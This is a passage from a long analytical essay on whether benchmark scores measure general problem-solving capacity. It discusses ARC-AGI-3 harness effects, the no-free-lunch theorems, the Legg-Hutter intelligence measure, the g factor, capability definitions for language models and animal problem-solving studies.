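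The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules. The designers wrote a win condition into each level, but the player has to work out what it is. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. Except in some easy opening levels, the designers required that a player moving at random win no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Storing an answer for every possible picture would also be infeasible, because the table would need about 10^4,932 entries.

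Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means only that some people can solve each one. The human standard for each level is roughly the median result among the people who finished it.

A system's score on a level is the square of the ratio of the human number of actions to its own. If the human standard is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. Credit for beating the human standard is capped, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first makes up a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

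This single number combines how many levels a system solves with how few actions it needs, which a tester might want to know separately. A system that finishes all five levels in twice the human number of actions scores 25 per cent. One that matches the human standard on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth scores 40 per cent, although it solved fewer levels. A tester cannot tell from either score how many levels the system solved.

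The score also covers only some of the facts on the list above. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning between moves is not counted in the score, so a system could think for a week before each move. The designers call their use of the number of actions to stand for data, time, computing and risk an "opinionated decision". They do report each run's monetary cost beside the score.

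Earlier practice is harder to check, because developers know far more than testers about what a model saw in training. The designers kept 110 of the 135 games private for this reason. They already had reason to worry from the earlier tests, which present puzzles as grids of numbers standing for colours. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, its written reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had neither given the colour code nor named the test. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included plenty of material from the earlier tests.

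### The model and its harness

The table gives leading scores from 2026. The July figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's page *Claude Opus 5*, published that month.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March launch, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

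The last two rows show the same model on the same private games with different harnesses, the software that feeds a model the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The run with the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

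TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The information the model could carry over from earlier turns seems to have mattered more than its reasoning effort.

A burglar guessing the combination to a lock needs half as many tries on average if he writes down his earlier guesses. If a tester reported his average without saying whether he had a pencil, readers could not tell what she had measured. Likewise, the score on ARC-AGI-3 measures the model and the harness together.

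TNW's headline overcorrects, because the model matters too. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared 99.9 with 7.8, which doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness.

Harnesses also differ in what they contribute. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its score. In one game where no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels. These settings help a model remember and contain no advice about the games.

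Before the launch, the designers had hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0.0 on another. That harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game, so part of the skill came from the people who wrote it, much as in Block's machine. Extra software does not always help. ARC Prize says that one entry in its 2026 contest had its best run with all the extra software switched off.

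ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, invented its own shorthand for them, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. People who think that solving a problem requires understanding it may find the rules more impressive than the score. A tester could check whether the rules guided Astra's play by changing a game halfway through and seeing whether Astra revised them.

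On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls the model a "meaningful step change", both in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. ARC Prize published Astra's two scores, 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 with the other, but said it was not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. The praise and the disclaimer are consistent, because the foundation defines such an intelligence as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the test covers turn-based games on a coloured grid. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly treats the ARC tests as aids to diagnosis, not as definitions of reasoning. A reader who rejects the foundation's definition, or has no use for the term, can still accept both scores.

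## Whether scores on different problems add up to one capacity

A locksmith and a mediator each try to open 20 combination locks and settle 20 quarrels between neighbours. A quarrel counts as settled if both neighbours sign an agreement within a week. The locksmith opens 18 locks and settles 6 quarrels, while the mediator opens 10 locks and settles 12 quarrels. If locks and quarrels count equally, the locksmith has the higher average, 60 per cent against 55. If quarrels count twice as much as locks, the mediator leads by 57 per cent to 50. The mediator leads whenever quarrels carry more than four sevenths of the weight.

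People who agree on how many locks the locksmith and the mediator each opened, and how many quarrels each settled, can still rank the two in either order, depending on how they weight locks against quarrels. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. For example, a police officer who opens 19 locks and settles 14 quarrels ranks above both under any weights. But deciding whether the locksmith or the mediator is better at solving problems in general requires either choosing weights or finding evidence that one capacity lies behind both scores.

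### Counting every possible problem

A tester who doesn't want to favour one kind of problem could count every possible problem equally. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that every solver then gets the same average score. In their set-up, a problem gives a value to each of a finite number of settings. The solver tries one setting at a time and can use all its earlier results to choose the next. The tester can score the values the solver finds in any way, for example by taking the highest.

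A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose there are three settings, A, B and C, each worth 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. One solver tries A, then tries B if A was worth 1 and C if A was worth 0. Over the eight problems, it finds each of the four possible sequences (0 then 0, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, and 1 then 1) twice. Any other rule gives the same tally, because each untried setting is worth 1 in exactly half of the problems that fit what the solver has seen.

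So if all problems count equally, a solver looking for high values does no better on average by moving towards higher values than by moving towards lower ones or picking at random. The theorem counts only tries at new settings, so a solver that forgets its guesses and repeats them can still do worse. It also leaves out the time that solvers spend thinking.

The silent lock is an example of such a tie. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all solvers tie exactly when shuffling the values among the settings always gives another problem in the set. For a silent lock, shuffling its values only changes which setting opens it, so the result is another of the 1,000 possible locks. A burglar who never repeats a guess therefore needs 500.5 tries on average, whatever order he guesses in. On the clicking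 lock, settings that share a correct digit also share a click. Shuffling would scatter the clicks at random, and no real lock behaves like that, so a listener can do better. Igel and Toussaint think problems in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition for a tie.

Wolpert has since complained that readers take the theorem to recommend equal weights. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he treats equal weights as a mathematical tool for showing that a method does well only when it fits the problems it is used on. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and their methods presumably suit the lists that interest them. Wolpert adds that knowing that real problems are unequally likely isn't enough, because one has to know which ones are likelier. If we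 average over all possible ways of weighting problems, the solvers tie again.

In Wolpert's most striking example, two scientists choose between theories by testing them on data they have held back. One picks the theory that did best on those data, and the other picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist predicts new data just as well as the first. Scientists still trust the first method over the second, and Wolpert says that this confidence depends on an assumption about the world that they share but have never managed to write down.

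If "problem-solving capacity" means average success over all possible problems, everyone who never repeats an attempt has the same amount of it. A measure that distinguishes between solvers has to weight some problems more than others.

### Giving simple problems more weight

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, proposed weights that depend only on how simple a problem is. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. The rewards are numbers, and those from any one environment add up to at most 1. The agent's score is

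Σ 2^(−K) × V

where the sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer program can describe. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's description length, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, and one with a 21-bit program about one in two million.

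Legg and Hutter could not weight the environments equally because there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and 8 will expect 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but the test-setter would mark 58 wrong.

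Their scores look sensible in easy cases. An agent that acts at random does badly almost everywhere. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked does better, since even very simple environments have some pattern it can use. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can play only chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

A tester can treat the rewards as a stated goal written in numbers, without making a value judgement. Legg and Hutter do describe a reward as a signal of how good the agent's situation is, but they also remark that a universe has no notion of reward for particular agents, and that the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system to give out the rewards.

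Simplicity weights break the tie between solvers, though perhaps not by much. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) applied weights of the same kind to search problems. They observe that most problems in an equally weighted list are nearly random, with no pattern for a solver to use, and that simplicity weights favour the patterned ones. They proved that some methods then find the highest value sooner than others on average, but that, under weak assumptions, no method a computer can carry out does much better than random search. A solver that excels at realistic problems might therefore have only a small advantage on this average.

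### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter call their test "unbiased" because it favours simpler environments, whatever those are. But a program's length depends on its language, so the tester has to fix the lengths by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. A translator lets a program for one machine run on another. If the translators are at most ten bits long, description lengths on the two machines differ by no more than ten bits, and weights by no more than a factor of about a thousand.

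Much smaller differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose locks and quarrels are the only environments, and the shortest program on one machine is 20 bits long for locks and 21 for quarrels. Locks then have twice the weight of quarrels, and the locksmith leads the mediator by 70 per cent to 53. If another machine swaps the two lengths, the mediator leads by 57 per cent to 50. Legg and Hutter list this dependence on the choice of machine as a weakness. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents if both machines are simple.

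Nine years later, Hutter helped to prove that the effect has almost no limit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine but that no computer could run. They imagine an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward for ever and any other leads to none. They choose a new machine on which this environment has such a short program that it carries 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent scores above 0.999 on this machine if it starts with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't.

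Making AIXI's first action a wrong one is enough to ruin its score. Another agent can get a high score if we choose a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that punishes any departure from that agent's behaviour. Leike and Hutter show that this is possible for any behaviour a computer can follow, including doing nothing.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural. One way to exclude them might be to require a short translator between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, but Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the choice to the ordinary machine. The requirement may also fail to exclude some rigged machines, since one that they construct needs only about ten extra bits to run any program written for the original. They also mention that Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine from the lengths of the translators between all machines, but failed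 because the calculation has no stable answer.

The result shows that the formula can't support the claim of neutrality, because somebody has to choose the machine and the choice can favour one solver over another. It doesn't show that two sensible programming languages would give very different rankings, and perhaps they usually wouldn't. The choice need not be a value judgement, since a researcher may simply prefer one programming language. But it is more damaging than the choice of a random baseline for a single problem, because it can put solvers in a different order. A reader can work out the new order only by knowing how each solver did in each environment.

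Even the police officer no longer clearly wins if the test includes every environment a computer can describe. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in all of these environments and better in at least one, because there is always an environment where the apparent loser scores higher. Testers can make comparisons that hold under any weighting of the environments only because they leave most environments out.

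### The general factor

People meet a tiny part of the range of possible problems, and within that part, those who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject usually did well in others. Psychologists have since found positive correlations among most mental tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means no such relation. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of these correlations. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the best single weighted sum of the scores accounts for 55 per cent of the variation in them.

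The correlations between scores determine how much the weights matter. If people who were good at locks were always equally good at quarrels, every set of weights would give the same ranking. If the two skills were unrelated, many pairs of people, like the locksmith and the mediator, would switch order when the weights changed. The correlations depend on who takes the tests and which tests they take. In Usenge, children who knew more about herbal remedies tended to score lower on an English vocabulary test, so no single ranking could represent both skills well.

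The positive correlations don't prove that a single capacity produces them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report the long-standing criticism that factor analysis can show a common cause is possible but can't rule out other explanations. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916. In a simple version of his idea, people have thousands of small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half of the skills that each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. The summary again accounts for 55 per cent of the variation, even though the correlations come only from the overlap in skills.

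### Learning to steer an unfamiliar system

Most intelligence tests consist of short questions that don't change while people think about them. In the early 1980s, psychologists in Germany began comparing these tests with computer simulations of jobs, which they called complex problem-solving tasks. *Overemphasized “g”* credits Frensch and Funke with defining these tasks as ones in which the system changes with time or with the user's actions, and at least some of its rules are unknown at the start.

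In one of the best-known simulations, students spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. *Complex Problem Solving* reports that IQ did not predict how well the town did, but that staying calm did, as did switching easily between analysing details and looking at the whole. In another simulation, people had to control the output of a sugar factory, and some of those who did best couldn't explain how the factory worked.

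The pioneers of this research had a low opinion of what they called "test intelligence". *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* recounts that they took correlations of zero between intelligence test scores and simulation scores as evidence that their simulations measured a separate ability. But one would also expect a correlation of zero if a simulation measured nothing consistently. To support their claim, the pioneers also had to show that scores on different simulations correlated with each other or predicted something else, and at first they showed neither. *The Impact of Symmetry* attributes the early results to design flaws and the simulations' poor reliability.

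Later studies found a clear but incomplete overlap. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between problem-solving and intelligence test scores, which means that the two kinds of test share about 19 per cent of their variation (0.43 squared). The correlation was strongest for the newest kind of problem-solving test. The kind of intelligence test made no significant difference, although *The Impact of Symmetry* cites more recent work in which broader intelligence tests gave higher correlations.

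The newest tests replace one long simulation with many short ones, each with a few controls that affect a few outcomes in unknown ways. A person first moves the controls to find out what they do, ideally changing one at a time, and then has to bring the outcomes to stated levels. These tests may correlate more strongly with intelligence tests than the long ones do simply because they are more reliable. Suppose that skill at steering systems and the ability behind IQ scores have a true correlation of 0.6, and that the IQ test has a reliability of 0.9. (Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error.) If a single long simulation has a reliability of 0.3, the standard formula predicts an observed correlation of about 0.31. The total score on ten separate simulations, each as reliable as that one, has a reliability of 0.81, and the predicted correlation rises to 0.51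 even though the true correlation is still 0.6.

The new tests may also just be more like intelligence tests. Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2017), in *Sometimes More is Too Much*, defend an earlier study that compared three of the new tests with the Tailorshop, an older simulation in which people manage a tailor's shop. That study concluded that the short tests are more valid, which Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, call an overgeneralisation. They argue in their subtitle that solving many simple problems is not complex problem solving. They accept that the short tests are useful for studying some parts of problem solving, but doubt that they measure the whole ability. The mayor of Lohhausen had to decide what mattered to the town, a decision that people don't have to make when a test gives them three sliders and two targets. A higher correlation with IQ can't settle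 this dispute, since it would be expected under both explanations.

### PISA 2012

The largest assessment to use such tasks did not use the word "intelligence". In 2012 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added a computer-based test of problem solving to PISA, its regular survey of 15-year-olds' skills. About 85,000 students in 44 countries and economies took it. In one published task, students have to work out how to control a new air conditioner without instructions. They move three sliders to find out which affect the temperature and which affect the humidity, record the connections in a diagram, and then have to reach target levels in no more than four steps.

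PISA defined problem solving as a capacity to understand and resolve situations where the method of solution is not immediately obvious, which is close to Duncker's definition. It also included a willingness to engage with such situations in order to achieve one's potential as a "constructive and reflective citizen". So the definition contains an evaluation even though it doesn't mention intelligence. The scoring of the air conditioner task doesn't use that part, since it depends only on whether a student reaches the target levels.

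Students in Japan averaged 552 points in problem solving, ahead of Shanghai's 536, but their mathematics average of 536 was well below Shanghai's 613. The order reversed even though the correlation between the two subjects across students was about 0.8. Large groups can rank differently in two strongly correlated subjects because students in a group can share teaching that favours one subject.

### Overlap and presupposition

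The same people may tend to do well on measures of problem solving and intelligence even if the first measure doesn't rely on the idea of intelligence. These correlations therefore don't show that it is a measure of intelligence under another name. It would rely on that idea if nobody could define or apply it without the idea. Taller people tend to have larger feet, but a shoe shop can measure feet without a concept of height. Similarly, a tester can record whether a student reached the target temperature without a concept of intelligence.

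*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) repeats an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. People once used "fish" for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap called "piscis". Most of the animals in the new class were also in the old one, but a zoologist can apply the new concept without consulting the old one, and can find out how much the two overlap by examining animals.

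A test of problem solving could presuppose intelligence in two ways. First, someone could define intelligence as complex problem solving, which Chen lists among six existing definitions. They couldn't then cite a correlation as evidence that the two are related, because their definition already makes them the same. Second, a test designer could keep only tasks that correlate with IQ scores. The record of how the designer chose the tasks would reveal this, but the size of the correlation might not.

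*Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* compares definitions rather than scores. Fluid ability is, roughly, the ability to reason about unfamiliar material, and many psychologists regard it as central to intelligence. According to the paper, general definitions of fluid ability and complex problem solving overlap "substantially, if not completely". More specific definitions differ, chiefly because complex problem solving may include knowledge of a particular field. For example, a person who already understands air conditioners has an advantage that tests of fluid ability are designed to remove. A tester of problem solving can include that knowledge, as long as she says so.

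### A cause or an index

Psychologists distinguish two ways in which a single number can relate to the scores it summarizes. In a reflective model, the number stands for something that causes the scores, much as a fever raises the readings on several thermometers. In a formative model, the number combines the scores, just as a price index combines the prices of bread, fuel and rent without causing them.

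Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, argue that the general factor, g, may be an index. They start from the mutualism model, in which a child's mental abilities help each other grow. For instance, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, and the knowledge from books makes new words easier to learn. The abilities then become positively correlated even if they had no common source. If this model is right, there is no separate thing called g to find in the brain or the genes. An intelligence score would be only a weighted sum, and the choice of weights would be a practical matter that depends mainly on how well each sum predicts what people want to know.

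Experiments could help decide between the models. If a single cause produces all the scores, practice at one test should raise the score on that test but not on the others, unless the practice changes the cause. If the mutualism model is right, a lasting improvement in one ability should slowly improve the abilities it supports. The results may be hard to interpret, since these benefits could take years to appear. Neither model implies that it is good to have a high score.

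A tester who only wants to describe performance can use an index. She can report that the locksmith scores 60 per cent with equal weights, and a reader who cares more about quarrels can recalculate the score with different weights. The tester needs more evidence to explain the score. "The locksmith opened the lock because of her high problem-solving capacity" presents the capacity as a cause, and a weighted sum of past results can't be what caused her to succeed.

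### One number for AI models

Tests of AI models raise the same questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing. It gives each model one number, for capability, and each benchmark two, for difficulty and for slope. The slope describes how sharply scores on the benchmark rise as capability increases. The expected score is

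1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer then looks for the numbers that best fit all the known results. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and 27 per cent on one with the same slope and a difficulty of 2. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, which Epoch fixes by giving chosen models set values.

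The index is useful because few models have been run on all the same benchmarks. If an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, other models that were run on both sets can link them. This matters a lot when leading models reach the top of a benchmark soon after it appears.

The formula gives each model only one capability, so the index can't show that there are two. In the simplest version of the method, where all slopes are equal, a model's capability depends only on its total score. A model with the opposite pattern, 27 per cent on the easy benchmark and 73 on the hard one, would therefore also get a 1. Only a reader who looked at the separate scores would see that the formula fits this model poorly. The choice of benchmarks also weights the skills being measured. If nine benchmarks test programming and one tests map reading, skill at programming will largely determine the index.

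Even if the formula fits well because models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the rest, this would be weak evidence for a single capacity inside the models. Newer models often have more computing power and more varied training behind them than older ones, and both could raise scores on every benchmark at once. The common cause would then be the developer's budget. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue more generally that attempts to find a g for AI systems face the same objection as factor analysis in humans. One check would be to compare models that cost about the same to train. If the correlations among their scores were much weaker, the index would mostly reflect differences in training budgets.

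### Profiles

Another approach is to report several numbers for each model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) defines 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of a particular field. Levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model follows written instructions to rate every question on every scale. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

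The ratings describe the tests as well as the systems. Zhou and colleagues found that a benchmark built from civil service examination questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also demanded a lot of specialised knowledge. A system could therefore fail it because it lacked either the reasoning or the knowledge. An average score wouldn't show which, though a profile might.

With a profile, a tester can still say that one system is better than another if it is ahead on every scale. How often this happens depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. If the 18 abilities were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen systems would be ahead on all of them in only about one in 131,000 pairs. If they were perfectly correlated, one system would always be ahead on all of them, and a single number would be enough to compare the two. Real systems fall somewhere between, and a tester who has their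 profiles can count the pairs in which one system is ahead on every scale.

A profile, like an index, depends on choices, because somebody has to decide that there are 18 scales and what belongs on each. "Logical reasoning" may combine skills that don't always occur together, just as "opening locks" combines listening for clicks with remembering earlier guesses. But readers can calculate an index from a profile by choosing weights, and they can't do the reverse.

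### Realists and pluralists

The choice between one number and many often reflects a disagreement about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two ends of a spectrum. Realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that science can discover, and that we can compare systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities with no common measure, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that ranking different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

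Oldenburg and colleagues argue that researchers rarely state whether they are realists or pluralists but reveal it in their methods. When larger models do better on many tests, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees improvement on those particular tests. When a model fails, realists tend to blame a lack of data or computing power, and pluralists to suspect a deeper mismatch. Oldenburg and colleagues consider Legg and Hutter's formula a clear example of realism, because using its weights presupposes that one can meaningfully add up results from different environments.

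A statistician can publish a price index without believing that bread and rent share a hidden essence, and a tester can likewise publish a weighted average of scores for opening locks and settling quarrels. It therefore seems too quick to treat combined scores as a sign of realism. The tester is committed to realism only if she also treats the total as a capacity that produced the scores.

The pluralists' favourite cases come from animals. Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which direction. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, this method would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are more useful. Realists can reply that ants and humans have different solutions to one problem, which is to plan a good route under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that this problem exists only in the observer's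 description. (They say that ants merely follow chemical gradients, which is an odd way to describe an animal that measures distance and direction.)

A tester who has set the goal can time an ant and a human on their way home, even if she agrees with the pluralists about where the problem comes from. The times alone don't show that the ant and the human share an ability. To show that, she would need evidence about how each one navigates and what happens when she changes the terrain.

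Oldenburg and colleagues also see a problem with pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes between them. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful to study. This is a serious problem for a pluralist who wants to keep the word, but not for a tester who only reports how long an ant takes to get home across sand and through a forest.

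## Whether a score predicts success on other problems

A landlord who hires the locksmith cares less about the 18 locks she opened in the test than about whether she can open his, which is a question about her capacity rather than her past performance. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids the word "intelligence" because it has no agreed definition, and uses "capability" to mean what an AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. The paper calls capability clearly observable, but nobody can observe the locksmith's success on the landlord's lock until she has opened it.

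A person's score on a test of opening locks might not show whether she can open another lock. She might not have been trying during the test, the tester might have marked her attempts wrongly, or the new lock might be unlike the ones in the test. With good records, a tester can often correct the marking without running the test again. The other two faults usually require new tests.

### What she would do if she tried

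Suppose the locksmith left the last two locks shut because she wanted lunch. Most people would still say she can open locks of that kind, meaning roughly that she would open them if she tried. Philosophers have analysed abilities in this conditional way since the early twentieth century. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the analysis to AI models, mainly language models, which produce text in response to a written prompt.

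The plain conditional needs some protection against coincidence. If somebody tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model will give the right answer without adding. Similarly, a man told only to set the wheels of a combination lock to 016 will open any lock that has that code.

Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, its output reliably succeeds over many examples when the output is best explained as directed at the task. For convenience, they call producing such output "trying", but they don't claim that the model wants anything. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. The idea is close to Yudkowsky's test for goals, since both depend on whether mentioning a goal improves an observer's predictions.

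One way to check whether a model is trying is to make two kinds of change to the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of" the numbers instead of using a plus sign. The model told to say 57 fails the first check. A model told to pick any number between 50 and 60 will probably fail the second, even if it happened to pick 57 the first time. A model that passes both checks but gets its sums wrong has tried and failed.

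The full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose many examples of the task and a rule for what counts as success.
2. Run the model on them under several sets of conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that fail a test for trying, which the tester has fixed in advance.
4. See whether the model succeeds reliably on the remaining examples under at least one set of conditions.

This explains some facts about language models. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt may help mostly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it try less often, but clever prompts can still bring out the harmful behaviour, so the model probably still has the capability. A fair comparison of two models may therefore need different prompts for each. The effect of the harness on ARC-AGI-3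 scores shows how much test conditions can matter.

Step 3 causes the most trouble because it can hide inability. A model that cannot add might answer 50 to every sum. It would then fail the first check for trying, and the tester would discard all of its mistakes. Harding and Sharadin do advise caution about a model that tries on only a narrow range of examples. A tester can alert readers to the danger by publishing how many outputs she discarded.

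They also discuss a model trained so effectively against hate speech that no prompt could make it try to produce any. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can. They suggest requiring that the model could succeed through some action it has a realistic chance of taking. Since the definition requires only that the model succeed under some conditions, the claim that a model can do something is easier to support than the claim that it cannot. A tester who has tried fifty prompts without success may not have thought of one that would work.

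None of this requires a good opinion of the model, but the word "reliably" needs a threshold that depends on what is at stake. If the task is giving instructions for a weapon, one success in a thousand attempts may be too many.

Some rival definitions of capability don't refer to trying. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one under which a model has a capability over a stated set of inputs if its outputs on that set match the correct ones. This definition is clear, but it helps the landlord only if his lock is in the set. Under another, a model can add if it contains a circuit that can add, even if that circuit is never active. A locksmith who knew all about clicks but never listened for them would meet this definition and still fail to open the landlord's door.

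### Animals that may not be trying

Biologists can't prompt an animal in words, so they have long had to worry about whether an animal that fails is unable to solve the problem or just not interested. They also mostly see failures. In earlier experiments, only 10 per cent of 135 meerkats and 15 per cent of 62 hyenas got the food out.

van Horik and Madden (2016), in *A problem with problem solving*, tested this with 200 pheasant chicks. A chick entered a small chamber on its own and found one mealworm lying free and another inside a transparent container. If it took the free worm, it counted as taking part, and if it got the second within two minutes, it had solved the problem. In one task the chick had to peck the lid off an upturned shot glass, and in another it had to flip the whole glass over. Later, a random half of the birds got a covered petri dish, which they could open by pulling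 a wire loop or a matchstick. Each bird met each task twice.

On the first attempt, 50 per cent of the participating birds solved the lid task, 43 per cent the flipping task and 46 per cent the dish task. Birds that solved one of the two shot-glass tasks, lid or flipping, tended to solve the other, but success on these tasks did not predict success with the dish. The successful birds had gone for the free worm sooner and pecked more at the apparatus. They were not significantly faster the second time, and of the 20 birds that opened the dish twice, nine changed their method. Van Horik and Madden conclude that differences in motivation alone could explain which birds succeeded.

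The evidence for motivation is good, but the evidence against learning is weaker. Two attempts give a bird little opportunity to improve, and the average time on the dish fell from 37 seconds to 24, though with only 20 birds that could be chance. The chicks were also 13 days old when they began the shot-glass tasks and 62 days old for the dish, so the failure to carry over may partly reflect seven weeks of growth.

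In one control trial, the dish was empty, and 12 of the 17 birds that took the free worm removed the lid, a higher rate than when there was a worm inside. A visible worm seems to have drawn pecks away from the loop and the matchstick to the lid above the worm, where pecking didn't help. Counting every lid removal as a solution would therefore give the birds their highest success rate when there was no food to reach.

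Results from other animals are mixed. Van Horik and Madden cite Griffin and Guez's 2014 review of how persistence, age, sex, earlier experience and fear of new objects affect innovation and problem solving, and note that the results for several of these factors conflict. In *Grow up, be persistent, and stay focused*, a study of free-ranging possums, 60 per cent of the animals that failed their first trial were on the lookout in its last second, and had apparently stopped feeding to watch for danger. In *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving*, eight of 35 animals learnt to open a box, and those that explored it in more varied ways were more likely to succeed. Varied exploration might be a sign of keenness or of skill.

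*How to solve novel problems* reports that motivation did not determine which wild great tits got into a blocked nest-box, because the successful birds spent less time on it than the others. But the researchers counted a successful bird's time only until it got in, and an unsuccessful bird's time until the test ended, so a bird that got in quickly would have a short time however motivated it was.

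In the best-known comparison between species, published in 2016, the zoologist Sarah Benson-Amram and her colleagues gave steel mesh boxes to 140 animals from 39 carnivore species in nine North American zoos. Each box held a favourite food, and the animal had to slide a bolt to open the door. It had 30 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Animals with Big Brains Are Better at Problem Solving*. Forty-nine animals (35 per cent) succeeded. Nine of the 13 bears opened the box, but none of the five animals from the mongoose family did.

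Species with large brains for their body size did better. The researchers controlled for how soon an animal approached the box and how long it worked at it, so eagerness, as far as those two measures capture it, does not fully explain the result. Speed of approach made no clear difference, unlike among the pheasants. Successful animals got quicker over repeated trials, which suggests they were learning how the bolt worked. In nine trials an animal opened the door but left the food, so even in a zoo an animal did not always have the same goal as the experimenter.

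The link with brain size cannot by itself show that the box measures a general capacity for solving problems. To test whether bigger-brained species are better at solving problems, the researchers had to assume that the box was a fair test of that ability, so citing the link as proof that the test is fair would be circular. They also used only one kind of box and tested between one and nine animals per species. A later review, *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, still calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability highly controversial.

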